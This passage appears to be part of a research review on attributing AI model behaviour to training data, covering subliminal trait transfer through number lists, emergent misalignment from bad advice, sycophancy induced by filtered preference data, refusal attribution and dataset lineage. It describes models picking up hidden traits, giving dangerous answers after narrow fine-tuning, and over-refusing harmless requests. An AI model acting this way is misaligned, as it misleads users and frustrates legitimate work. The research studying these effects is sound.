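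The strength of subliminal learning also varies between models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, and added actors, politicians and chess moves. The effect was largest in Qwen. Training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%. Yet Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait or task. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise reports meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models.

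A model that seems immune to transfer may still show it when trained differently. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) saw very little transfer in two Llama models under the usual method. Transfer appeared when they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, or when they added 16 arbitrary tokens to the student's system prompt. Nobody seems to have tried either change on Ministral.

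### Green instead of emerald

Most of these studies checked only whether the student acquired the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked at related traits as well. They used sets of 30 cities, animals or colours, trained a student for each teacher trait, and measured how much more probable each of the 30 answers had become. If $p_0$ and $p_z$ are the probabilities before and after training on data from a teacher with trait $z$, the transfer to trait $z'$ is

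$$SL(z,z')=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_z(z'\mid q)}{p_0(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

where the average is over questions $q$ such as "What's your favorite color?" In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508, a trait from the same group did, as when a teacher that liked emerald mainly increased the student's preference for green.

A developer who measured only emerald would therefore miss much of the data's effect. The same could happen with safety data if a teacher model's caution about one subject made the student cautious about related subjects, but Zhao and Zhong did not test such behaviour.

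### What a single example can earn

Suppose that 10,000 interchangeable lists of numbers together raise the rate of owl answers by 48 points. The Shapley value of each list is then 0.0048 points. To distinguish a difference that small from chance, we would need about 870 million answers from each of two models, even if training were deterministic. In practice training is random, and Wang and Jia's tests with different seeds showed that this randomness can badly scramble a ranking.

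A list's contribution also depends on how many other lists there are. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, high-rank students learned almost nothing from 10,000 lists but a great deal from 500,000. Credit rules that give more weight to small sets of lists would score nearly every list at zero. Leave-one-out would too, because removing one list from half a million makes no measurable difference.

Influence functions might still find the examples responsible for the behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three open models and three preferred animals for each. They ranked the examples by estimated influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate student on each group. If the estimates are good, the student trained on the top group should strongly prefer the animal, and the one trained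 on the bottom group should show little or no preference for it.

For dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, the preference fell almost steadily from the top group to the bottom. For elephants in the same model, the order was much less regular. In OLMo-3-7B, the scores barely separated the groups for any animal except dogs. The researchers found no consistent explanation for the differences, so a developer would have to validate the scores in each new setting.

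Scores for single tokens worked better than scores for whole examples. In the Qwen dog experiment, training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as training on all of them. The signal seems to lie in a small share of tokens scattered over many examples rather than being spread evenly, so averaging over an example hides some of it.

The most effective method overall was to look for divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. These tokens made up about a tenth of the data. Finding them requires several comparison teachers, so even this method of crediting the text depends on the models that could have produced it.

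### Crediting the teacher or its prompt

A much more informative comparison comes from Cloud and colleagues, who also trained control students on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt. This reruns the generator with only the prompt changed, which is what people who favour changing descendants along with their source recommend. If the control numbers don't affect the preference, the prompt accounts for the whole 48-point change.

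We still have to choose a rule for dividing the 48 points between the prompt and the run. The prompt has no effect unless the teacher runs, and the teacher's numbers don't increase the preference for owls without the prompt. The Shapley value gives the prompt and the run 24 points each. Counting the source first gives the prompt zero and the run 48, as it did with the written safety policy. Crediting the prompt and the numbers with 48 each would count the same effect twice. But the 48-point comparison is enough for a developer who wants to know what to change.

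Merging related examples into one unit helps less, because the lists are related by their shared teacher rather than by resemblance. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Without records of which teacher produced each list, comparing the lists would be unlikely to show which ones to merge.

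The dataset as a whole does contain evidence of the prompt. Hu and colleagues point out that if a model generates responses $y$ under the prompt $s^*$, the expected loss of the same model under another prompt $s$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y\mid x,s^*)\,\Vert\,p(y\mid x,s)\bigr)$$

The second term measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. It is zero when $s=s^*$, so no prompt can fit the data better than the original. The method searches for a readable prompt with a low loss. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, it found a prompt naming that animal.

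It also recovered the animal from lists from which the student had learned nothing. The recovered prompt therefore describes the teacher's behaviour well, but it cannot show that the student learned that behaviour, and if the student's behaviour didn't change, there is no credit to assign.

### Why safety data may be different

The owl experiments deliberately exclude any text that could teach the trait directly. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests, however, trains it on refusals, and the wording and reasons in those refusals can teach any competent model something. The owl experiments therefore don't show that the text of safety data hardly matters.

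In Anthropic's experiments, Kutasov and colleagues removed an ethical instruction before training. The instruction closely resembles the hidden prompt that gave a teacher model its preference for owls, so the generating model may have carried the behaviour. But the instruction also put more explicit ethical reasoning into the conversations, so the text alone may explain why the student improved. The experiments can't separate the two explanations.

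Training a student with a different base model on the same conversations would help separate the effect of the text from that of the generating model. If the student's behaviour improved about as much, the text would probably deserve most of the credit. A smaller improvement would be harder to interpret, because some models learn less from the same text.

The apparent exceptions to the need for a shared base model also suggest that content matters. In "phantom transfer", a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions, and the preference can spread to students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that later work traced this spread to subtle clues in the answers, which people and language models can often identify. They found only weak transfer of number-based preferences between different base models.

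A model can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. Hu and colleagues used a small model to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000 existing preference pairs. They kept the pairs for which prompting the model to be sycophantic most increased its preference for the chosen response. Training on these pairs made students more sycophantic, including students built from unrelated models. Other people and models had written all the text, so it is natural to credit the filter and its prompt.

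### Tracing a student's sentences to a model

Another approach starts from what the student writes. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, presented a method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 for sorting a distilled model's reasoning by origin. The distilled model answers a new question, and the researchers split its answer into sentences. They then calculate how probable each sentence is, in its context, under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The score for a sentence of $K$ tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

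$$p=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Bigr)$$

A sentence is *shared* if all three scores are within a small threshold $\alpha$ of each other. Otherwise it is *teacher-originated* if the teacher's score exceeds the original student's by more than a second threshold $\beta$, and *student-originated* if the reverse is true. The remaining sentences are *boosted*, which usually means that both original models found them about equally likely and distillation made them likelier. With both thresholds at 0.1, some invented scores would give:

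| Original student | Teacher | Distilled student | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 | shared |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | teacher-originated |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | student-originated |
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 | boosted |

Liu and colleagues applied this to three open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, more than 70% of sentences were teacher-originated or boosted. Teacher-originated sentences were most common near the start of a response, where the model analyses the question and plans. In LIMO-v2, correct answers contained more boosted sentences in their later parts than incorrect answers did, while the reverse was true in the two smaller models. Distillation had apparently strengthened some of the students' unhelpful behaviours as well as helpful ones.

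The method could detect a subliminal trait because it compares models and doesn't need a matching training example. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a prompted teacher named its favourite animal 98% of the time, while the original model named that animal about 5% of the time. A student's owl answer would therefore count as coming from the teacher, even though no training example mentioned an owl.

The labels describe probabilities, so they can't establish what caused the student to write a sentence. A teacher may assign a high probability to a sentence that the student learned elsewhere, and the student might still write it if the developer removed the teacher's data. LIMO-v2 learned from several teachers, so Liu and colleagues had to repeat the analysis with different ones.

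### Unsafe behaviour from the base model

Some behaviour comes from the student's original model rather than from the teacher or its text. Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers that remained after deliberative alignment to this original model, and used the finding to make the student safer. The trained student wrote eight responses to each request, and the researchers chose the one whose last token had an internal representation least similar to its representation in the original model.

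Across 42 combinations of teacher and student, this selection reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three safety benchmarks. Choosing a response at random made almost no difference. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. However, the selection also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

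The results show that resemblance to the original model is a useful warning sign, but they don't prove that every unsafe response comes from that model. Safety training moves a model away from its starting point, so we would expect a typical refusal to look less like the original model's output regardless of where the unsafe responses came from. A stronger test would be to give the same safety data to base models with different unsafe habits and check whether each model kept its own habits.

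If Pathmanathan and Huang are right, a developer who searches the fine-tuning data for the cause of a harmful answer may not find one, because the model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning. An example can still get a low score because training on it did not remove that behaviour, but deleting the example would not make the model safer.

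## Whether the scores predict what happens when data are removed

A developer can check whether scores are worth acting on by removing the highest-scoring data and retraining the model. No experiment can refute an axiom about how credit should behave, but a developer who uses any credit rule's scores to choose data is making a prediction about the next model, and retraining can test that prediction.

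### The retraining test

The developer scores every unit for one behaviour, removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring units and trains a new model with the same settings. If the scores are informative, the behaviour will change more than it does when the same amount of data is removed at random. The developer can also remove the lowest-scoring units to test whether low scores are informative.

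The linear datamodeling score tests all the attribution scores, including those in the middle of the ranking. The developer trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data, predicts the result of each run by adding up the scores of the units in its subset, and calculates the rank correlation between predictions and results. This takes hundreds of training runs. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, supports the check. For models too large to retrain so often, it provides a set of synthetic facts for testing whether attribution can find the training texts that imply an answer.

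Supporters of all four views can test their scores by retraining, but they must define removal. In the earlier mix of human refusals H and rewrites S, removing H loses 10 points if S stays, 30 if the model writes S without H, and 60 if S is removed too. The definition can decide which rule passes. Source-first scoring gives H 40 points and S 20, so H alone should beat S alone. With the existing files, S alone does better, by 50 points to 40, and the rank correlation over the four coalitions is 0.8 instead of 1. If S disappears whenever H is missing, S alone gains nothing, so source-first scoring ranks the two correctly, unlike the symmetric scores of 25 for H and 35 for S.

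Overlap is a problem for the test as well. The methods in *Bergson* assume that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. This assumption fails for overlapping data such as H and S. Repetition also makes the influential texts harder to find. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that attribution consistently got worse as repetition and distractors were added to the training data. Isolating the few tokens that carried the evidence improved recall of the right documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

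### Synthetic tasks with recorded lineage

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, October 2026) applies the retraining test to tabular foundation models, which are trained on thousands of small tables to predict the missing labels in a new one.

A generator called O'PRIOR made 5,000 such practice tasks. For each task it recorded the structure behind the data and whether it had added missing values, hidden common causes, misleading shortcuts or a shift between the example rows and the rows to predict. The researchers trained a small model on the tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured its average ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing scores 0.5.

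They then ranked the tasks with influence functions, removed some and retrained from scratch for the same number of updates. Removing the top 5% lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003. The influence scores therefore identified tasks that mattered, although the effect was small and four random removals give only a rough idea of the noise. Removing the top 10% lowered ROC-AUC by 0.012, no more than removing the top 5% did, compared with 0.004 for random removal.

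The researchers also checked whether the scores agreed with the recorded lineage. For example, if the behaviour is how well the model copes with shortcuts, we might expect tasks that contain shortcuts to rank highly. Across the types of lineage, a task with the relevant setting outranked one without it only 55% to 62% of the time (chance would be 50%). The scores matched the lineage better at the top of the ranking. The next table compares influence functions with three other methods. TracIn compares gradients at several points during training, TRAK compares compressed gradients, and representation similarity compares the model's internal activity.

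| Method | Extra loss from removing the top 10% instead of a random 10% | Shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to their overall share | Extra loss when removing only shortcut tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 1.60 times | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 1.81 times | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 1.10 times | 0.008 |
| Representation similarity | −0.005 | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

TracIn was best at identifying tasks with the right lineage, but influence functions were better at predicting the effect of removal. The last column compares removing the highest-ranked shortcut tasks with removing random shortcut tasks, so every removed task had the same kind of lineage. Removing the highest-ranked ones still had a larger effect. For other combinations of behaviour and lineage, the results were mixed or inconclusive.

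This is a reason for caution about assigning credit from lineage alone. A lineage record can correctly identify the source of a rewrite even if that source made no difference to the student. Source-first and causal rules are less vulnerable to this problem because they use lineage to choose which coalitions or interventions to consider, and then measure utilities. But they still rely on a record that retraining has not tested when they give the overlap to the ancestor or remove the descendant along with the ancestor.

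The result doesn't carry over directly to sources and rewrites, because "lineage" in this study means the generator's settings, and no task descended from another. Bouadi and colleagues leave records that span several generations of data to future work.

Their results also give some support to scoring related data together. Individual tasks can substitute for each other, so two runs may give high scores to different tasks that teach the same thing. When the researchers averaged the scores by generator setting, every method's scores became slightly more consistent between runs. For influence functions, the average rank correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.91 (the paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86).

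### Bad advice that spreads

The best retraining tests on safety behaviour concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained on bad career advice may start giving dangerous answers about medical emergencies.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether some bad examples do more of this damage than others. They used three existing datasets of 6,000 examples each, with wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education. In most experiments, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 9. An answer below 3 counted as misaligned.

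To score the training examples, the researchers weighted each of the misaligned model's answers by how much better or worse it was than the average answer to the same question. The resulting gradient reflected the difference between bad and good answers, so examples did not score highly merely for teaching the model to give advice. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. They trained on each filtered version of the data 12 times, with different initialisations and data orders.

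| 20% of the career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| none | about 45% |
| random examples | about 45% |
| most influential | about 40% |
| least influential | almost 55% |
| most harmful according to WildGuard | little change |
| least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing a fifth of the data could therefore lower misalignment by 5 points or raise it by nearly 10. Keeping the number of training steps constant barely changed these results.

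The ranking was also informative for examples in the middle. The researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on one tenth at a time. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 points, and training on the least influential lowered it by about 20. The misalignment rate clearly trended downward from the most to the least influential tenth, though it did not fall at every step.

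Training on a well-chosen 5% of the data produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, and a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The effect of the remaining examples therefore depends heavily on which other examples are in the training set. They would misalign a model trained on them alone, but adding them to the worst 5% seems to reduce misalignment slightly. A leave-one-out score and a Shapley value could easily disagree about such examples even if both were exact.

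In another test, half the advice was good. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good almost perfectly, with an ROC-AUC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence functions, but filtering by influence changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. As with the synthetic tasks, being better at recognising a type of data did not make a method better at predicting the effect of removing it.

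It is still unclear what makes an example influential. In one of the ten most influential examples, the advice to someone returning to work was to claim they had spent their career gap undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the ten least influential, an engineer asked for an advanced course and got a recommendation for a beginners' course. Influence scores correlated moderately with how wrong and overconfident the advice was, but filtering on such qualities worked less well than filtering on influence.

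The scores also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues tested 11 models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, and all became misaligned. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the other two datasets. Removing the examples ranked highest for one model usually reduced misalignment in another model too, but less than using that model's own ranking. If payment depended on such scores, an author's share would change with the developer's choice of base model.

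### Scoring by concept

An influence function usually starts from particular answers, so it can favour training examples that merely share their wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start instead from a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the activity on test input $x$, then $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. Up to sign, the score of training example $z$ is

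$$\nabla_\theta\bigl[v\cdot a(x)\bigr]^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

This is the ordinary influence formula with the trait in place of the answer. Simplifying it in several steps, including replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, gives a method called a vector filter, which measures how strongly the trait is present in the training example itself. The filter took 57 seconds on 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for either influence method.

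The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four synthetic datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They used each method to choose different fractions of the data to remove or keep, retrained the models, and had a language model rate the results for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait, and training on only the top 10% to 20% often produced a model with more of the trait than training on everything. Training Qwen on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of only about 1, while training it on the selected examples gave scores about ten times as high. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions throughout. The vector filter was competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed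 completely on the mathematics data, where the harmful examples contain no obviously evil text.

Another test of the methods used OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

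Both studies scored each example separately and did not record lineage, meaning which examples came from the same prompt, source or generating model. Kowal and colleagues describe their four misalignment datasets as synthetic, and Paulo and colleagues don't say who wrote the advice. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 used one part of the lineage, the generating model, but did not compare ways of dividing credit between a source and its descendants.

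### Credit for refusing

Most of this research traces harmful behaviour, which is easier to study in one respect because fine-tuning can change it more. OLMo 3 gave aligned answers to more than 95% of the test questions before it trained on bad advice, so there was a large change to trace to the fine-tuning data. A chat model usually refuses many harmful requests already, so training it on aligned examples may change less. *Traceprop* (2026), which presents a method for computing attribution during training, found that every attribution method it tested gave almost no signal when a pre-trained model used LoRA to learn a task it could already partly do. The paper suggests that the model relied on its existing abilities and barely depended on any single example, which may also apply to aligned behaviour.

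Most of what we know about crediting good behaviour comes from removing whole steps, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the final rewrite. The Shapley values that Tamine and colleagues calculated for preference data did not measure refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) does score individual examples for refusal and then retrains.

They began with a simple model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often label, supplied 75 features related to harmful or harmless requests. The researchers then fitted weights $W$ that predict the log-probability of the words "I can't" from those features:

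$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Here $X$ contains the features for each test prompt, $Y$ contains the log-probabilities, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. For each of 200 training pairs, half refusals and half helpful answers, they took one small training step and measured the change in $W$, written $\Delta W_i$ for pair $i$. The pair's score is $\Delta W_i\cdot W$, which is positive when the pair strengthens the existing pattern.

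Some pairs had surprising effects. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog made the model more likely to refuse violent requests and requests about religious and ethnic groups, but more willing to answer requests about copyright permissions. The researchers looked for pairs whose main effect seemed unrelated to their content, removed them and retrained the model. They did this once using an automatic threshold to choose the pairs, and once after people had reviewed the flagged pairs.

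| Training data | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 74 | 4 |
| all 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| pairs left after automatic removal | 96 | 36 |
| pairs left after human review | 96 | 28 |

Removal after human review prevented ten unnecessary refusals and lost only one useful one. That is promising, but Habibi and colleagues used a single random seed and did not remove pairs at random for comparison. The removals also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers in the training data, which could make a model refuse less no matter which refusals were removed. Automatic removal hardly helped, so the improvement may owe more to the reviewers' judgement than to the scores.

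### Methods that disagree

If attribution methods gave similar rankings, it would matter less which one a developer tested. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods came from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-embedding models and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination.

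Rank correlations between methods were low across families and often only moderate within them. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, only embedding and word-matching methods exceeded 65%. These patterns were similar across base models, so changing the base model would probably not make the methods agree.

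Gradient similarity and influence functions had almost no rank correlation, yet the scores from one predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that methods can agree about pairs without agreeing on the whole ranking. However, their test fits a new weight for every test item, and the weight can be negative. Two exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as perfectly predictable from each other, although they would lead a developer to remove examples from opposite ends of the ranked dataset.

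The methods sometimes grouped safety data in unexpected ways. For example, refusals were placed close to answers about a model's knowledge cutoff, probably because both explain what the model won't or can't do. The study did not retrain any models to check which methods were right. It warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, which would be a particular problem if scores determined payments.

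### Training runs that differ

Some disagreement comes from chance, as Wang and Jia's tests showed, and the usual remedy is to average over several runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the average can hide an effect that matters. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of a behaviour over many training runs on dataset $D$. They define the influence of example $z$ as

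$$\Delta\bigl(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\bigr)$$

where $\Delta$ is any chosen measure of how two distributions differ. It could compare the averages, as attribution usually does, or the variances, or the overall shapes.

In a small curve-fitting problem, one training example changed the average prediction most, and a different one changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. Some images of handwritten digits also affected the variance a lot and the average very little, and retraining confirmed this.

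Suppose a model trained with a certain refusal example always refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. Without that example, half the training runs produce models that refuse 80 and half produce models that refuse 100. The average is 90 either way, so leave-one-out based on the average would give the example no credit. But a developer who needs at least 85 refusals would fail half the time without it. If the utility were the share of runs that reach 85, leave-one-out would credit the example with 50 percentage points. Any of the credit rules could use that utility.

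Mlodozeniec and colleagues also partly answer the objection that influence functions require a loss with a single lowest point. They prove that, under other assumptions, the same formula approximates how removing data shifts the distribution of trained models after long training. This helps explain why influence functions can pass retraining tests on networks whose loss has no single lowest point.

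### Influence that fades as data grows

A larger training set can leave less for any method to find. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied image generators and asked how much they could change a generated image by removing any one unit of training data. If $y$ is the original image and $y'_i$ is the image the model would have generated without unit $i$, they define the counterfactual radius as the largest distance between them:

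$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\,d(y,y'_i)$$

Retraining a model without each unit in turn would take too much compute, so the researchers built generators from many components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off every component trained on it and generated again with the same random noise.

They trained 24 of these generators on sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. This happened whether a unit was one image, all the images of one person or all the work of one artist. The radius also shrank when they retrained 1,282 ordinary models at a small scale, and when they always removed one of 96 equal parts to keep the removed share constant.

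When Dai and Gifford tested black-and-white images of digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever unit of training data they removed. They call such images unattributable, but that conclusion depends on removing one unit at a time, so it can miss the influence of copies, just as leave-one-out does. A Shapley value would still credit the copies, and so would a rule that merged them. Attribution decay is therefore stronger evidence against leave-one-out than against these methods, though it also means that a fair score for one example may be too small to measure.

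MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) says it is still an open question whether attribution decays the same way in large language models. The bad-advice experiments are at least consistent with such decay, since removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed misalignment.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare symmetric credit with source-first or causal credit on a safety behaviour using model-generated data. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) sets out an ordered rule for supervised machine learning, and later experiments by Zheng and colleagues covered classifiers and simulated survey answers. The studies of emergent misalignment examine a relevant behaviour but do not record which examples descend from which sources.

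A fairly small experiment could combine the two:

1. Collect three sets of human-written refusals on different topics and have one model rewrite each set. This gives six units in three families.
2. Have the same model write a replacement for each set of rewrites without seeing the human refusals.
3. Fine-tune a small model on every combination. Each family can contribute nothing, its originals, its rewrites, both, or only the replacement, so there are $5^3=125$ training sets. Five random seeds for each would take 625 runs.
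4. Measure refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones separately, on new prompts.
5. Estimate scores under each rule from half of the training sets, and use them to predict the results of the other half.

The developer could use the same runs for all four views. Symmetric scoring would use the sets in which the rewrites keep their text, and source-first scoring would use only those in which no rewrite appears without its originals. Causal scoring would use the replacements or drop the rewrites when their source is missing. Burnat and Davidson would merge each family into one unit, which requires only the eight sets in which every family is complete or absent.

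The predictions should cover three decisions: deleting the originals while keeping the rewrites, withdrawing both, and having the model write without the originals. Testing only one of these would give an unfair advantage to the rule that defines removal in the same way. Repeating everything with a student from a different model family would double the number of runs but help show how much of the effect depends on the generating model.

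If identical runs varied by 4 refusals in 100, as in the earlier example, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is small enough to distinguish losses of 10, 30 and 60 points, but not to distinguish two rules whose predictions differ by only a point or two.

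## How well the ancestry of training data can be established

In the invented mix, S is known to be a rewrite of H. With real data, the developer may not know whether one text descends from another, and three of the four views depend on this kind of information. Source-first scoring requires knowing which data came first, causal scoring requires knowing what else would change if a source were missing, and merging requires knowing which texts are versions of each other.

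### Family trees of public datasets

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, reconstructed the ancestry of 83 widely used post-training datasets. Language models did most of the work, in four steps:

1. One model reads a dataset's page on Hugging Face and finds the papers, code and blog posts that describe it.
2. Other models read this material and list the datasets that went into making it, leaving out those it mentions only as tests or comparisons. For each source they note how the makers used it, the supporting passage and a confidence rating.
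3. Another model matches informal names to exact datasets and deletes any link that lacks evidence or whose source is newer than its descendant.
4. The process repeats for every source it finds, until it reaches datasets with no known source or from before 2020.

The 83 datasets grew into a network of 430, with 971 links. For 212 of the 430, the search found no source dataset.

| Subject | Datasets | Average depth in generations | No known source |
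|---|---|---|---|
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% |
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% |

Some datasets are counted under several subjects, and safety data has no separate category. Reuse is most common in mathematics, where one collection of competition problems is a direct source for 19 other datasets.

Datasets in the network often inherit the same source by more than one route. For example, open-instruct-v1 includes the older dataset self_instruct both directly and through a third dataset, Alpaca. As a result, exact duplicates make up 46% of open-instruct-v1. Only 17 of the 83 datasets had a duplication rate above 1%, but that rate doesn't count rewritten copies.

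Datasets also inherit test questions from their sources. Caco-1.3M contains 38% of the mathematics test Omni-MATH, although its makers never added the test. The questions came from two source datasets that contained 79% and 58% of the test. Tamine and colleagues estimated the value of parts of UltraFeedback, which contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer who used TruthfulQA scores to measure utility might therefore credit UltraFeedback partly for containing the test questions.

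The accuracy of the links is hard to judge because people checked only those with low confidence ratings, and the paper does not estimate how many links are wrong or missing. If a dataset's description says only that it is "based on" another, the system may record that the first includes the second unchanged. A developer who relied on that label could mistake a valuable rewrite for a copy. Reading the descriptions also can't reveal a source that the datasets' makers didn't mention.

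An earlier version of the network gives some idea of the uncertainty. *OpenDataArena*, from the same laboratory, applied a similar procedure to 70 datasets and found 411 datasets and 941 links. It put the average depth in mathematics at 5.18 generations, compared with 2.92 in the later study. Part of the gap probably comes from what the two studies counted, since the earlier mathematics network had 378 datasets and the later one 99. But the later study names OmniThought as the deepest dataset, at nine generations, while showing elsewhere that OmniThought-0528 descends from it. The depths are best read as rough estimates.

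These networks also leave out the models that generated the data. *Tracing the Roots* treats one of the Magpie datasets as an original source, although language models generated both its requests and its answers. *Model Maps* (2026) fills part of this gap by tracing the ancestry of models. Many of the training datasets it covers draw on output from OpenAI's models, and Ai2 pre-trained OLMo 3 partly on text that OLMo 2 had generated. A developer who wants to credit a teacher model needs to trace the ancestry of both datasets and models.

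### Identifying the model that wrote a passage

If nobody kept a record, it may still be possible to tell from the text which model wrote it. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier on passages about financial risk written by seven language models, then had other models rewrite the test passages.

| Test passages | Generator named correctly |
|---|---|
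| original | 98.7% |
| translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| paraphrased | 53.1% |
| rewritten to avoid identification | 46.9% |
| rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Guessing would score about 14%. The classifier's failure on rewritten text matters for safety data, which is routinely rewritten. Reflection's pipeline for Beam uses a separate model to rewrite the reasoning in every retained answer, which is close to the kind of change that made the classifier fail. A rewritten passage also has two sources, so a label that correctly names one of them is still incomplete.

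Armstrong also let a classifier decline to answer when several sources seemed plausible. After paraphrasing, it usually declined, and it named a single wrong source in only 0.3% of cases. After the change of style, this happened in 41% of cases. Payments based on such labels would often go to the wrong party, with no warning that the source was uncertain.

Training a classifier on examples of the same kinds of rewriting raised its accuracy above 99%. When Armstrong left one kind out of training, accuracy on that kind averaged 96%, but it was 83% when the change of style was left out. A developer who knows how a pipeline rewrote its data could therefore build a good classifier, but probably already has records that are better evidence. Text from an unfamiliar pipeline is harder to classify. The method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached 74% accuracy when both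 the subject matter and the model version differed from those in training, 9 points better than the best earlier method.

### Whether knowing the source helps to choose data

Armstrong's second experiment tested whether source information helps a developer pick better training data. In each of three rounds, a small Qwen model generated 160 passages, and Armstrong kept 80 and trained the model on them. One selection rule kept the passages that the classifier assigned to a source with the least confidence. Another kept those that were most predictable under a separate model.

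Training on its own output made the model steadily worse at predicting human text, at about the same rate under both rules. Its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, grew by 7.37 points a round with the source-based rule, 7.54 with the other rule and 7.39 with random selection. The difference between the two rules could easily have arisen by chance ($p=0.746$). However, with five runs for each rule, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so it does not show that the rules are equally good.

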